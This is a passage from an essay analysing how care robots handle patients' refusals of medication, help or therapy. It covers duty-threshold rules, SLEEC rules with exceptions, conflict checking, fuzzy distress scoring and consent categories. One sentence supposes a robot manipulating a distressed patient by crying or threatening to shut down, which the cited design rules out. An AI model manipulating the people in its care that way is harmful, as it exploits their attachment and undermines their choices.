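- The harm difference is at least 1.
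- The benefit difference is at least 3.
- The harm difference is at least −1, the benefit difference at least −3 and the autonomy difference at least −1.

Suppose a care home resident refuses a mild painkiller that would make him slightly more comfortable. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, score a refusal like this. Anderson and Anderson score a refusal in which preventing harm matters more, such as refusing an essential drug. They score only harm and autonomy, so benefit is 0 in the table.

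| | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mild painkiller:** notify | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Do not notify | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Difference | 0 | +2 | −4 |
| **Essential drug:** notify | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Do not notify | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Difference | +2 | 0 | −2 |

For the painkiller, the harm difference is below 1, the benefit difference is below 3 and the autonomy difference is below −1, so the robot leaves the resident alone. (Hooker and Kim use a wider autonomy scale than the rule does. On the rule's scale, the autonomy difference would be −2, which gives the same result.) For the essential drug, the harm difference of 2 is enough for the robot to contact the overseer.

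Similar refusals can also show how the program learns. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) explain that it starts with a rule that makes every action preferable to every other, then raises the thresholds until no wrong answer passes. Suppose an ethicist enters the painkiller first, scored on the narrower scale. Notifying is wrong here and has an autonomy difference of −2, so the program can exclude it by requiring a difference of at least −1. The essential drug breaks that requirement, because notifying is right in that case but also has an autonomy difference of −2. The program adds an alternative condition, a harm difference of at least 1, and stops applying the original condition when the harm difference is below −1. If the ethicist then enters a drug with a large benefit, the program adds the two benefit thresholds in the same way. These three refusals are only an illustration,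 but they are enough to produce the published rule.

GenEth can also find gaps in the scoring. If two cases have identical scores but the ethicist wants different answers, either one of the answers is wrong or the scores leave out a relevant difference between the cases. If the scores are incomplete, the ethicist has to add a duty or widen a scale until the cases' scores differ.

### When the decision flips

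The robot's decision depends on how long ago the patient missed the dose. The figures below are invented and assume that harm and lost benefit build up evenly over eight hours, while the autonomy difference stays at −2. A missed dose can cause at most 1 point of lost benefit for the mild painkiller, 2 for a drug that greatly improves the patient's life, and 1 point of harm for the essential drug. Notifying gains as many points as not notifying loses, so the difference between the two options is twice the points built up so far.

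| Hours since the missed dose | Mild painkiller (threshold 3) | Very beneficial drug (threshold 3) | Essential drug (threshold 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.25, notify |
| 7 | 1.75 | 3.5, notify | 1.75, notify |
| 8 | 2 | 4, notify | 2, notify |

The robot tells someone about the refusal after four hours for the essential drug and after six for the very beneficial one. It never does so for the painkiller, however long the resident goes without it. These times depend heavily on the overseer's estimates. If a doctor entered 24 hours instead of eight for the essential drug, the robot would wait 12 hours before telling anyone.

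The scale is also coarse, with only one step of harm on either side of zero. Missing a drug that prevents a rash could therefore score the same as missing one that prevents a stroke, and only the number of hours would distinguish the two cases.

The robot's rule also drops MedEthEx's protection for fully autonomous refusals. A doctor who followed MedEthEx would accept the refusal of the man who declines an antibiotic for religious reasons, but the robot would report him, because a harm difference of 1 is enough whatever the autonomy score. The robot would do this even though, according to Scientific American, its designers assume the patient is a competent adult.

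The difference is defensible if the robot only passes the question on to a nurse, who, unlike a robot that has heard "no" twice, can find out whether the man understands what he is refusing and why. But this defence depends on the nurse then accepting a fully autonomous refusal, and the robot's rule does not ensure that.

### The 2018 eldercare robot

The later version has more to do than give reminders. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, list six actions: charging, reminding, engaging with the patient, warning, notifying and looking for a task. The robot scores each of them on seven duties:

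- honour commitments
- stay ready for work
- minimise harm to the patient
- do the patient good
- avoid leaving the patient without interaction
- respect autonomy
- prevent long periods of immobility

The scores depend on ten perceptions, including a low battery, a refused dose and an ignored warning. The robot fills in a table of 42 scores, ranks the actions with its learned rule and carries out the top one. In a sample table, reminding scores +1 for honouring commitments and −1 for readiness, while charging scores the reverse, and the robot gives the reminder. Because a single ranking covers all its actions, the robot does not need a separate rule for when a refusal should interrupt its other work.

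In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) ran the system in simulation and on a real robot. These runs showed that a machine can choose its actions this way, but not whether it chooses well.

Anderson and Anderson (2015) use what they call an Ethical Turing Test, which compares a program's answers with those of ethicists. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* reports the results for four of GenEth's rules, covering medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists each answered 28 multiple-choice questions, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the program's. On every question, most of the ethicists agreed with the program.

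The test was easier than the headline figure suggests. About 60% of the questions were cases the program had trained on, and one of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that ethicist, 95 of 112 answers (85%) matched the program's. The test also used written descriptions, so it could not show whether a robot would recognise a refusal, score it correctly or treat a real patient well.

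### Why the robot never forces treatment

In MedEthEx, a score of −2 for autonomy would mean forcing treatment on the patient. The designers left that score out because they would never force treatment. They count another attempt to persuade the patient as only a minor violation of autonomy.

MedEthEx's rule would reject forced treatment even if someone added it as an option. If a patient's refusal was not fully autonomous, forcing treatment would score −2 on autonomy and accepting the refusal would score +1, a difference of −3, which is below what any of the conditions allow. The reminder rule would permit force if an engineer gave Nao the ability to put a pill in someone's mouth. A harm difference of 1 would then be enough to rank this above accepting the refusal, whatever the effect on the patient's autonomy. Nao's patients are safe from force because it is not on the robot's list of actions,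 so anyone who extends the list has to check the rule again.

An explicit ban on manipulation would be safer. In *Robot Assistance in Medication Management Tasks*, Wilson considers Patty, who is distressed and does not want her pills, and her robot, SAM. Giving her the medicine against her will could be battery. SAM might also exploit her attachment to it by crying or threatening to shut down, but Wilson's design rules out such manipulation as unethical before the robot compares its other options. SAM can then reason with Patty or listen to her worries. Listening may not get her to take the pill on time, but Wilson values the trust it could build. MedEthEx cannot make these distinctions because it treats "try again" as one action, whether the doctor explains the risks honestly or plays on the patient's fears.

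### Whose numbers, and whose consensus

Hooker and Kim object that the method rests on intuition. The rule follows logically from the cases, but people supplied both the scores and the right answers. The Andersons defend using ethicists for this by arguing that years of careful thought about ethics make people better judges of it. Hooker and Kim reply that professionals' moral intuitions are much like everyone else's, but their evidence is indirect. They acknowledge that a review they cite examined whether ethicists live by their own beliefs, not how good their intuitions are.

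The scoring is a more serious weakness. In Anderson and Anderson's example, a resident is busy talking and puts off a medicine meant to make him more comfortable. EthEl counts the delay as a small loss of benefit and lets him wait. Later it takes into account a doctor's warning that he will soon be in a lot of pain, and counts the delay as harm instead. When he ignores a second reminder and an explanation, it tells a nurse. Much of the change comes from treating pain as harm rather than as a lack of comfort. The required difference is 3 for benefit but only 1 for harm, so whoever decides how to classify pain may already have decided whether the robot calls the nurse.

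The Andersons say that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. They expect such cases to be uncommon in the work robots will do, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how to treat one another. They add that GenEth can show whether ethicists disagree about which duties matter, how far an action satisfies them, or how much weight each duty carries.

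Hooker and Kim point out that a machine sometimes has to choose, since doing nothing is also a choice. This objection applies strongly to a reminder robot. When a patient has refused a dose and the experts are split, the robot can keep quiet or tell someone. Leaving the decision to a human isn't neutral here, because it means notifying the overseer, which may be exactly what the patient doesn't want.

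The problem appeared in the Andersons' own test, where refused treatment, the subject on which they had trained MedEthEx, was the most contested of the four areas. They respond that machines are unlikely to work in such a sensitive area, and that agreement on medication reminders was clearer. But a robot that reports a refused dose is making a version of the same decision.

A designer could ask the public as well as ethicists. Robohub asked its readers about the case of Annie, an elderly woman who refuses her medication, because it reasoned that users will decide whether care robots succeed. The readers' answers could show a designer what people expect, but even if most of them would want a nurse to be told, they cannot consent on behalf of a patient who would not.

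Hooker and Kim also think that a number is the wrong way to represent autonomy. They imagine a company that gives false evidence to send an innocent manager to prison, because this would raise its share price and benefit 10,000 people. To forbid this, they argue, the Andersons would have to score the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001, but only at −2 if there were one shareholder. This would be a good objection to a system that added up its scores, but the learned rules compare each duty with a threshold, so MedEthEx accepts a fully autonomous refusal however high the other scores are. The objection works better against the reminder rule, in which enough harm or benefit overrides any degree of autonomy.

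Their alternative is to ask whether one person's action interferes with what another has actually decided to do. If someone means to cross the road when no cars are coming, pulling them out of the path of a car they have not seen does not violate their autonomy. Similarly, if a patient has decided to skip a pill only if it is safe to do so, a nurse does not violate his autonomy by telling him that it isn't. But if he knows the danger and still refuses, a nurse who stopped him from carrying out that decision would violate his autonomy. A robot could use this test only if it could find out why the patient was refusing, and Nao's rule does not include his reasons.

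### Is telling the overseer an override?

The Andersons treat notifying the overseer as reducing the patient's autonomy. According to Scientific American, a robot could violate that autonomy by notifying the overseer too soon or reminding the patient too often. In the sample table for the later robot, Anderson and colleagues score warning the patient −1 for autonomy and notifying the overseer −2, the lowest score in the table.

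But a robot can reduce a person's autonomy without overriding a choice. As with the man on the kitchen floor, whether escalating counts as an override depends on whether the person has told the robot to keep quiet. The resident who ignored EthEl had not, and he still had not taken his medicine when the nurse arrived, so the robot escalated without overriding him. If he had asked it to tell nobody, its message would have overridden that request but not his decision about the pill.

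The Andersons' scores cannot record this difference, because they include only one number for autonomy and the patient has made two choices. A designer could score the two choices separately, or ask patients, when they first get the robot, whom it may tell about a missed dose. Designers now face this decision in products as well as prototypes. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger, 2026) describes how ElliQ, a companion robot for older people, can track its user's medicines and notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell.

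The overseer's response to the robot's report matters more than the report itself. A nurse who asks the patient why he refused leaves the decision with him, but one who crushes the pill into his food overrides it. In that case, the robot's report made the override possible.

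## A person falls and refuses help: rules with exceptions

A designer who distrusts scores can instead write override conditions as ordinary sentences with exceptions. Engineers call these SLEEC rules because they cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. The usual form is "when this happens, do that, unless some condition holds, in which case do something else", and each "unless" clause is called a defeater.

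*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes how to write such rules for a robot that helps people dress. Users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers start from broad principles such as privacy and autonomy. For each principle, they look for a proxy, something the robot can detect or do that stands in for that principle. They then write a simple rule and add an exception for each situation they find in which it would go wrong, until nobody raises a new concern. The robot therefore carries out moral decisions that people have made in advance.

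### The curtains rule

In the standard example, a nursing-home resident tells a robot to open the curtains. The robot normally opens them, but if the resident is undressed, it keeps them closed and explains why. If the resident is also highly distressed, it opens them.

| The resident is | Calm | Highly distressed |
|---|---|---|
| Dressed | Open | Open |
| Undressed | Keep closed and explain | Open |

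This rule is difficult to reconcile with soft paternalism. Feinberg thinks strong emotion makes a choice less voluntary, so a calm resident who knows she is undressed and wants daylight should have a stronger claim to be obeyed than a distressed one. Under the rule, the robot refuses the calm resident and obeys the distressed one. That makes sense if the exception is meant to relieve distress, but then the rule protects her welfare rather than her authority to decide. If she cannot reach the curtains herself, refusing her when she is calm is hard paternalism, unless the aim is to spare people outside from seeing her undressed.

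*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) translates the rule into logic so that software can work out what the robot must do. The main difficulty is the word "unless". "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" seems to imply that Ana will miss the meeting if she is in Rome, but a speaker could add that she may join remotely from there. Troquard and colleagues therefore follow the philosopher W. V. O. Quine and read "P unless Q" as "if not Q, then P", which leaves open what happens when Q is true. The words "in which case R" then add "if Q, then R".

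Let *a* mean that the resident asks, *d* that she is dressed and *h* that she is highly distressed. Let *o* be an obligation to open the curtains, *n* an obligation not to open them and *s* an obligation to say why. The rule then becomes three statements:

- *a* ∧ *d* → *o*
- *a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ ¬*h* → *n* ∧ *s*
- *a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ *h* → *o*

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "if… then". Standard logic software can derive the robot's obligations from the facts its sensors provide.

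### Which exception wins

When several exceptions apply, the robot follows the last true one, but researchers interpret this in two ways. For Calinescu and colleagues, the robot follows the last exception whose condition is true, whether or not the earlier ones are true. In the translation by Troquard and colleagues, an exception counts only if all the exceptions before it are also true. The two interpretations give the same results for the curtains rule but differ for some other rules.

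*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* gives a mealtime rule for a rehabilitation robot that looks after patients with diabetes. If a patient is not ready to eat, the robot reminds him. If he is asleep, it wakes him gently. If he is in REM sleep, it lets him sleep and informs a nurse, and if he is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), it alerts the nurse. The rule can be read in two ways when the patient is awake and at risk of hypoglycaemia. On Calinescu and colleagues' reading, the robot alerts the nurse. The robot's software uses the other reading, in which it checks no further exceptions once it finds that he is awake, so it only reminds him to eat.

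The difference also matters for consent. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule that a medical robot does not examine patients of a certain religion, unless the patient directs otherwise, unless there is a medical emergency. If the last true exception always takes precedence, an emergency lifts the ban even for a conscious patient who has just refused. If each exception depends on the ones before it, the ban still applies in an emergency to an unconscious patient who never gave any direction. A careful designer would want neither result, and the people who agreed to the English sentence may not have noticed that it could be read both ways.

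### A fall, a refusal and a smoke alarm

In a paper from March 2026, Calinescu and colleagues apply the method to the home robot from a project called ALMI. The robot, a wheeled machine with an arm, supports someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments. The project team planned its tasks with prospective users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. Three of its rules are:

| Rule | Event | Normal response | Exception |
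|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | It is mealtime | Tell the user within 10 minutes | If the user is busy, remind them later |
| R2 | The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | None |
| R3 | A person is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | If the person does not assent, do not call for 4 minutes |

R2 gives the user no say, which the harm principle can justify when a fire threatens the neighbours. R3 is meant to protect autonomy, but the robot cannot detect that directly, so the designers use assent as a proxy and rely on speech recognition to detect assent.

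R2 and R3 can conflict. Suppose a man falls, refuses help and has left a pan on the stove:

| Minutes after the fall | What happens | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | He falls and refuses help | R3 forbids a call until minute 4 |
| 1 | The smoke alarm sounds | R2 requires a call by minute 3 |
| 3 | The deadline for the call passes | The robot has broken R2, but calling earlier would have broken R3 |

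The ban lasts four minutes in the paper's table of rules but three in its discussion. With a four-minute ban, the robot cannot obey both rules if the alarm sounds less than two minutes after the fall. With a three-minute ban, the limit is one minute. Calinescu and colleagues say the conflict arises if the alarm sounds within three minutes, which matches neither version.

Software can find such conflicts before anyone builds the robot. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) describes a program, SLEECVAL, that translates the rules into tock-CSP, a formal language in which each "tock" marks one unit of time. A program called a model checker then searches possible sequences of events for one that leaves the robot unable to obey both rules. The same kind of software can also check whether a robot's design follows its rules. In one ALMI design,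 the robot finished fetching ingredients before it dealt with a fall. The checker found a sequence in which the user assented, but the robot made the call after five minutes instead of four.

That method compares rules in pairs. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a tool that checks the whole set at once. It looks for what *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) calls a situational conflict, in which the robot has broken no rule so far but will have to break one whatever it does next. It can also report that a rule is redundant, that the rules allow something harmful, or that they prevent the robot from doing its job.

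These tools treat the names of events as labels with no meaning. Feng and colleagues give the example of a robot that must mute its notifications when its battery is low and also send the user a warning. A checker detects no conflict because no rule states that muting notifications would stop the warning. Feng and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 suggest such connections, then removed inconsistent ones automatically and asked people to review the rest.

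Calinescu and colleagues suggest resolving the fire conflict by cutting R3's ban to one minute. This works if the alarm sounds after the fall, because the robot still has at least a minute to call once the ban ends. It can still fail if the alarm sounds first. Suppose the man trips on his way out of the kitchen 90 seconds after the alarm and refuses help, and the robot has not yet called. The one-minute ban lasts until two and a half minutes after the alarm, but R2 requires a call within two minutes of the alarm.

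A better solution is to split "call emergency support" into two actions, one for each kind of call it now covers. The man has refused only medical help, so his refusal would block the medical call without affecting the other.

### When silence counts as refusal

The whole-set checker found a more serious problem with R3, which is intended to protect the person's autonomy. An unconscious man cannot assent, so the robot treats him as if he had refused. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that the robot could never call for help for an unresponsive person on the floor. Strictly, R3 bans the call for only four minutes, but the rules don't require the robot to call after that, so he could still be left without help.

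"Does not assent" covers very different situations. A man may have said "don't call anyone", or he may be unconscious. He may be awake but unable to hear the question or speak, or his answer may show that he is confused. In these cases, he exercises his authority over the decision only if he clearly refuses and understands the situation.

Calinescu and colleagues repair the rule by applying the ban only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot can find out by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply. The repaired rule still has three gaps:

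- It does not state what happens after the one-minute ban. The exception has replaced the duty to call, so if the man refuses and loses consciousness two minutes later, nothing requires the robot to check him again.
- The ban forbids every call during that minute. Read literally, it applies even if he changes his mind and asks for help.
- When the paper describes how to program the rule, it leaves out the new condition. The robot again needs the user's assent before it can call, so an engineer who followed this description would bring back the original fault.

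A set of rules that waits for an actual refusal would avoid these problems:

1. When a person is on the floor, ask within one minute whether they want help.
2. One minute after asking, and every minute after that until they get up, check on them and call medical help within a minute. The exception is a person who is responsive, has clearly refused and has not changed their mind, in which case do not call before the next check.
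3. When the smoke alarm sounds, call the fire service within two minutes.

Under these rules, the robot would call for help for an unconscious man within three minutes of his fall. If he refused help and later collapsed or changed his mind, it would call within two minutes. The rules would also lead to some unwanted calls for people who are conscious but do not answer, so the robot should also accept a gesture or a button press as a refusal. The robot can often tell from speech or movement that someone is still alert, so it can check on them without asking the same question every minute.

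These rules put no limit on how long a capable man can go on refusing. A designer might want the robot to tell someone eventually. *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a care robot that accepts a patient's refusal of a non-critical medicine but reports it to a human supervisor after a set number of refusals. Repetition is a poor reason for reporting a refusal, since someone who gives the same answer five times has probably made up his mind. Signs that he is getting weaker or more confused would be a better reason. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee that people will think of every exception. They also acknowledge that preventing harm should not always come first, because the harm may be trivial and the loss of autonomy grave.

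### Refusing food to a patient with diabetes

The rehabilitation robot in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, which dates from April 2026, has rules that restrict patients more directly. The paper marks each part of a rule with the principles it supports or violates, and its tags acknowledge that two of the robot's responses to requests for food reduce autonomy:

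| What the patient asks for | Response tagged as reducing autonomy | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Food outside mealtimes | Explain why he cannot eat now | If his blood sugar is low, give him an approved snack and inform the nurse |
| Food that is not on his diet | Explain why he should keep to the diet and serve the planned meal | If his exercise results allow it or he is particularly distressed, serve a different approved food |

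Both exceptions are tagged as gains in autonomy, but they give the patient very little authority. He gets a snack because his blood sugar is low, and even the alternative meal has to fit his diet. His wishes count only when they agree with the medical plan or when he is upset enough.

A separate layer of software imposes these rules on the robot, a method called runtime enforcement. One part turns sensor readings into conditions, so that a room at 26°C or above counts as too warm. Another runs the rules and works out what the robot must do. A third turns the result into tasks, which replace whatever the robot had planned. If the robot's main program had decided to bring the patient a biscuit, the enforcement layer would make the robot explain the diet instead. As with Marie and her drinks, this refusal blocks the patient's choice if he depends on the robot for food.

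The researchers ran 750 simulated test cases, and the software chose the expected response in every one. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average and at most 104, which is fast enough for a robot serving meals. Evaluating the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds of that, but in tests with much larger rule sets, this time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses.

The tests show that the software follows its rules but not that the rules are good, because the researchers derived the expected responses from the same rules, interpreted in the same way. A test in which the robot failed to alert the nurse about an awake patient at risk of hypoglycaemia would therefore count as a success. The researchers also tried the system on a humanoid robot, but only with a rule about exercise.

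Four academics reviewed the rules and generally judged them correct and effective. Their comments led to some improvements, including a rule that makes the robot ask before it leaves the door open in a warm room. They disagreed about whether withholding a patient's data when he hasn't consented to its release protects his autonomy or simply obeys the law. All four worked in computing-related fields and had published on SLEEC rules. They could judge whether the rules were clear and consistent, but patients, nurses and dietitians would have been better able to judge whether the benefits justified the loss of autonomy.

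Soft paternalism supports only part of what the robot does. Explaining the diet is like warning the man at Mill's bridge, and the robot may hold back the food until it knows the patient understands. If he then says the biscuit is worth it, a soft paternalist has no reason to keep refusing him. One biscuit usually does little harm, so on Feinberg's sliding scale his choice does not have to be especially careful. Low blood sugar can cause confusion, so the patient whose judgement is most doubtful may be the one the robot gives a snack to.

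The centre could also defend the rules by saying that patients agreed to a strict diet when they joined the programme, but the rules do not check whether they did. Another defence is that a kitchen may decide what it serves, which is reasonable if patients can easily get other food. Otherwise, the rules should include a further exception so that the robot brings the food if a competent adult has heard the explanation and still wants it. The centre could easily add this, because the software lets people change the rules without reprogramming the robot. The paper also suggests letting patients negotiate with the robot over what it must do.

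### Degrees of distress

Several of these rules depend on whether someone is "distressed" and treat the answer as always yes or no. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) rewrite the curtains rule in fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true. They also replace "unless" with a sequence of "if" and "else if", which they consider less ambiguous.

The resident decides what counts as being dressed. In the example, she sets a threshold of 0.8 and gives each kind of clothing a score: 1 for a dress, 0.5 for trousers or a skirt, 0.4 for a top and 0.1 for something like socks or a hat. A top and trousers add up to 0.9, so she is dressed, but a top alone is not enough. Extra pairs of socks add nothing. This gives her more authority than the original rule, because the robot applies her own standard of modesty.

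Distress is harder to measure. The robot classifies the resident's age as young, middle-aged or old, and her blood pressure, heart rate and temperature as low, medium or high. Someone can belong partly to two groups. Each combination of groups points to low, medium or high distress, worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The robot combines them in a weighted average:

*D* = Σ(*wᵢ* × *Dᵢ*) / Σ*wᵢ*

Here *Dᵢ* is the distress value for one combination, and *wᵢ* is how well that combination fits her, as measured by its worst-fitting reading. The robot opens the curtains for an undressed resident if *D* is above 0.6. In Assadi and Inverardi's example, *D* is 0.635, so the robot opens them.

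That result depends heavily on the cut-off, which someone has to choose even when fuzzy logic represents degrees of distress. Assadi and Inverardi chose 0.6 because they consider high distress dominant above that value. But 0.635 is slightly closer to the value for medium distress than to that for high distress. A cut-off halfway between the two, at 0.65, would have kept the curtains closed.

The measurements are also a doubtful guide to how someone feels. For a 40-year-old, the system counts a heart rate as fully high only above 180 beats a minute, about the maximum for someone that age in hard exercise. A resident could be crying in bed with a heart rate of 110, which the system would class as medium. A fever could raise her score even if she felt calm. When a resident can speak, the robot would learn more by asking her why she wants the curtains open than by measuring her pulse.

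### A patient who stops the monitoring

A refusal is harder to handle when it also removes the evidence that the person needs help. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of body sensors that tracks a patient's vital signs and detects emergencies. In one situation, a patient whose assessed risk is high tells the system to stop, asks for privacy and does not consent to it alerting anyone. One rule requires the system to notify a caregiver and another forbids this, so the LEGOS-SLEEC tool would report a situational conflict.

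The robot beside the fallen man can respect his refusal and keep checking on him. If the sensors stop, the system cannot detect whether the patient gets worse, so it has only one good opportunity to make sure he understands. It could tell him what the readings show and ask him to confirm his choice. If he clearly confirms it, soft paternalism requires the system to stop monitoring and not notify the caregiver. If he does not answer or seems confused, which may be a symptom of the illness it has detected, it should notify the caregiver.

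Silva Junior and colleagues resolve a related case, though not this one. A patient withdraws consent to some of the monitoring while the system is tracking him outdoors. Two specialists in software requirements and the engineer responsible for the system met to discuss what it should do. The engineer objected that switching off the sensors would defeat the system's main purpose. The three agreed to keep the sensors running, anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it, and they removed the rule that restricted outdoor tracking.

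No patients took part in the meeting. The paper's approach also treats safety as a fixed constraint, and autonomy and privacy as values open to compromise, which favours continued monitoring from the start. The patient had asked the system to stop collecting some of his data. Anonymising that data protects his identity, but continuing to collect it still overrides his choice. The compromise may not protect his health either, because nobody can use truly anonymous data to send him help.

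## A care-home resident declines therapy: consent, refusal and the capacity to decide

Most refusals in a care home are less dramatic than switching off a medical monitor. For example, a robot reminds a resident that physiotherapy is about to start and offers to walk her there, but she says she would rather stay in her chair. Missing one session will hardly hurt her, but she could lose the ability to walk if she misses them all.

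In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) asked people at a Swiss nursing home how a robot should behave in this situation. The planned robot would find residents, remind them of their appointments, guide them to the therapy room and hand them over to the therapist. The 23 participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, participants chose from 14 cards the three values that mattered most for each of the robot's tasks. The researchers also held two focus groups, and in one of them three residents watched a real robot demonstrate parts of the job.

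### Encourage, then accept

Every group thought that the resident should have the final say. Every group except the residents also stressed that the robot should try to motivate her before it gave up. As one relative put it, "It should motivate but not decide." A therapist explained that staff always try at least twice, but doubted that a robot could tell someone who was wavering from someone who had made up her mind. Therapists also wanted to hear about refusals so that they could step in. Together these views make a rule:

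1. Remind the resident of the session and offer to go with her.
2. If she declines, explain the benefits and encourage her.
3. If she still declines, accept her answer.
4. Tell the care staff and the therapist.

Zhong and Schmiedel do not specify how staff respond to the report in the last step. As with a refused pill, that response matters most.

If the robot notices that a resident feels unwell, Zhong and Schmiedel want it to ask her permission before telling the caregivers. They don't require permission to report a refused session, although she may have refused because she felt unwell. The robot could tell the therapist that she is not coming and give her reasons only if she agrees.

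The groups disagreed more about the journey back. Some residents wanted to return to their rooms alone. One was reluctant to tell the robot where to go, and another did not want to "burden" it. A caregiver objected that some residents cannot judge the danger and that staff might not find them afterwards: "In this case, safety comes first." Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot should negotiate with the resident, accept her decision and then notify staff.

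The caregiver is concerned about the risk to the resident, her ability to judge that risk, and the time staff would spend looking for her. The search time gives the home a reason to know where she is, but not to forbid her to walk. Of these concerns, only her ability to judge the risk affects whether the decision is hers.

Participants mentioned competence more often than any other value, and autonomy ranked far lower. Zhong and Schmiedel think this may be because autonomy came up mainly when a resident refused therapy, while safety mattered throughout the robot's job. A designer who weighted each value by how often it was mentioned would therefore undervalue autonomy in the one situation where participants agreed that it should take priority.

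### Four kinds of consent

A robot that guides people has to work out whether they have agreed to come. Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions are the Norm*, borrow categories for this from the common law on intentional torts, such as battery and false imprisonment.

Actual consent means that the person really is willing, which she may express in words or actions. Sarathy and colleagues describe a robot waiter that may take a customer's plate because he asks it to or has arranged his knife and fork to show that he has finished. A resident who gets up and takes the robot's arm similarly shows that she is willing. On this account, consent is a state of mind, so a robot can only have evidence of it.

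Apparent consent exists when the robot reasonably but mistakenly believes that a person is willing. The customer may have put his cutlery in the finished position by accident, and the resident may be following the robot because she thinks it is taking her to lunch. According to Sarathy and colleagues, apparent consent can permit an act that is still morally wrong. It lasts only as long as the mistake is reasonable. If the resident asks what soup is being served at lunch, the robot should stop and explain where they are going.

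Presumed consent applies when the robot knows that a person has not agreed but reasonably believes that she would if asked. The paper's example is a robot that pushes someone out of the path of a car. In a care home, the robot might catch a resident who trips. Presuming consent requires either a strong justification, such as an emergency, or contact so minor and customary that few people would mind. Here the robot cannot presume consent to therapy, because it has asked the resident and she has said no.

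Under constructive consent, the law treats a person as consenting even when she objects, because a reasonable person would consent. Sarathy and colleagues illustrate it with a police officer who makes a driver wait in his car while the officer clears the scene of an accident. They give no robot example, but a robot might keep a resident out of a corridor for a few minutes while staff resuscitate someone there. Calling this consent is misleading, since it is an override with a justification. Constructive consent also covers only minor acts, so it would not allow the robot to take a resident to therapy against her will.

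Sarathy and colleagues also warn that a person who doesn't object may still be reluctant. In their example, a taxi driver takes a route through an area that his passenger associates with past trauma, and she says nothing. The driver may have a legal defence, but he should notice her discomfort and look for another route. A resident who gives in after the robot's second attempt may also be reluctant, so the robot should offer her another chance to turn back once they have set off.

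The paper also separates cues that ALMI's rule for falls, for example, would lump together as "does not assent". Applied to therapy, they call for different responses:

| What the resident says | Effect on consent | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, let's go" | Grants it | Walk with her |
| "No, I'm not going" | Denies it | Accept her answer |
| "Not yet" | Withholds it for now | Come back a little later |
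| "Only if Anna takes me" | Makes it conditional | Fetch Anna, or treat the answer as a refusal |
| "I want to go back", halfway there | Revokes it | Turn round |

### What a consent record should contain

A robot that works in the same building for months cannot ask about everything afresh each day, so it needs a record of what each person has allowed. "Consents to robot: yes" would be useless, because nobody could tell from it what she had agreed to. An invented record for one permission shows what it needs:

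| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Who consented | The resident herself, in a conversation with a nurse |
| To what | The robot may knock and enter her room |
| For what purpose | To remind her of therapy, and for nothing else |
| What she knew | That the robot has a camera, and who can see the pictures |
| Until when | Three months, or until the robot gets new functions |
| How she can withdraw it | By telling the robot or any member of staff, with immediate effect |
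| Who may decide in her place | Her appointed attorney, only for decisions she lacks capacity to make |

Entries like the second have to be specific to each resident. In Zhong and Schmiedel's study, one resident was happy for the robot to knock and come in, while another wanted it to ask permission first.

The interests of staff and residents are most likely to clash when a resident withdraws consent. Zhong and Schmiedel describe an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, in which a robot monitors the bathroom for falls and the older person asks it to stop filming. Medical staff wanted to respect the request at once, but caregivers thought they needed the pictures to do their job. The researchers then designed software that analyses the person's joint movements without storing the pictures. Like the anonymised outdoor tracking, this protects the person's privacy better but does not grant the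 request.

Deciding who may act in someone's place is also delicate. *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015) analyses the same focus groups that discussed Louis's falls. In the story they were given, Louis also used his robot to play poker online, and his family wanted to reprogram it to stop him. Professional carers pointed out that nothing in the story suggested he lacked capacity, and some suspected the family of protecting their inheritance. Some older participants were more sympathetic to the relatives, who would have to "pick up the pieces" if he ran into debt.

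A relative can have a legitimate interest in a decision without having the authority to make it. In England and Wales, being next of kin does not give a daughter the power to consent for her mother. She needs a lasting power of attorney that covers health and welfare, or an appointment by the Court of Protection. A robot that accepted instructions from anyone listed as "family" would give relatives more power than the law does.

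A record of the resident's past consent allows the robot to ask her fewer questions, but it should not outweigh a present refusal unless she arranged for that in advance.

### Can people give informed consent to a social robot?

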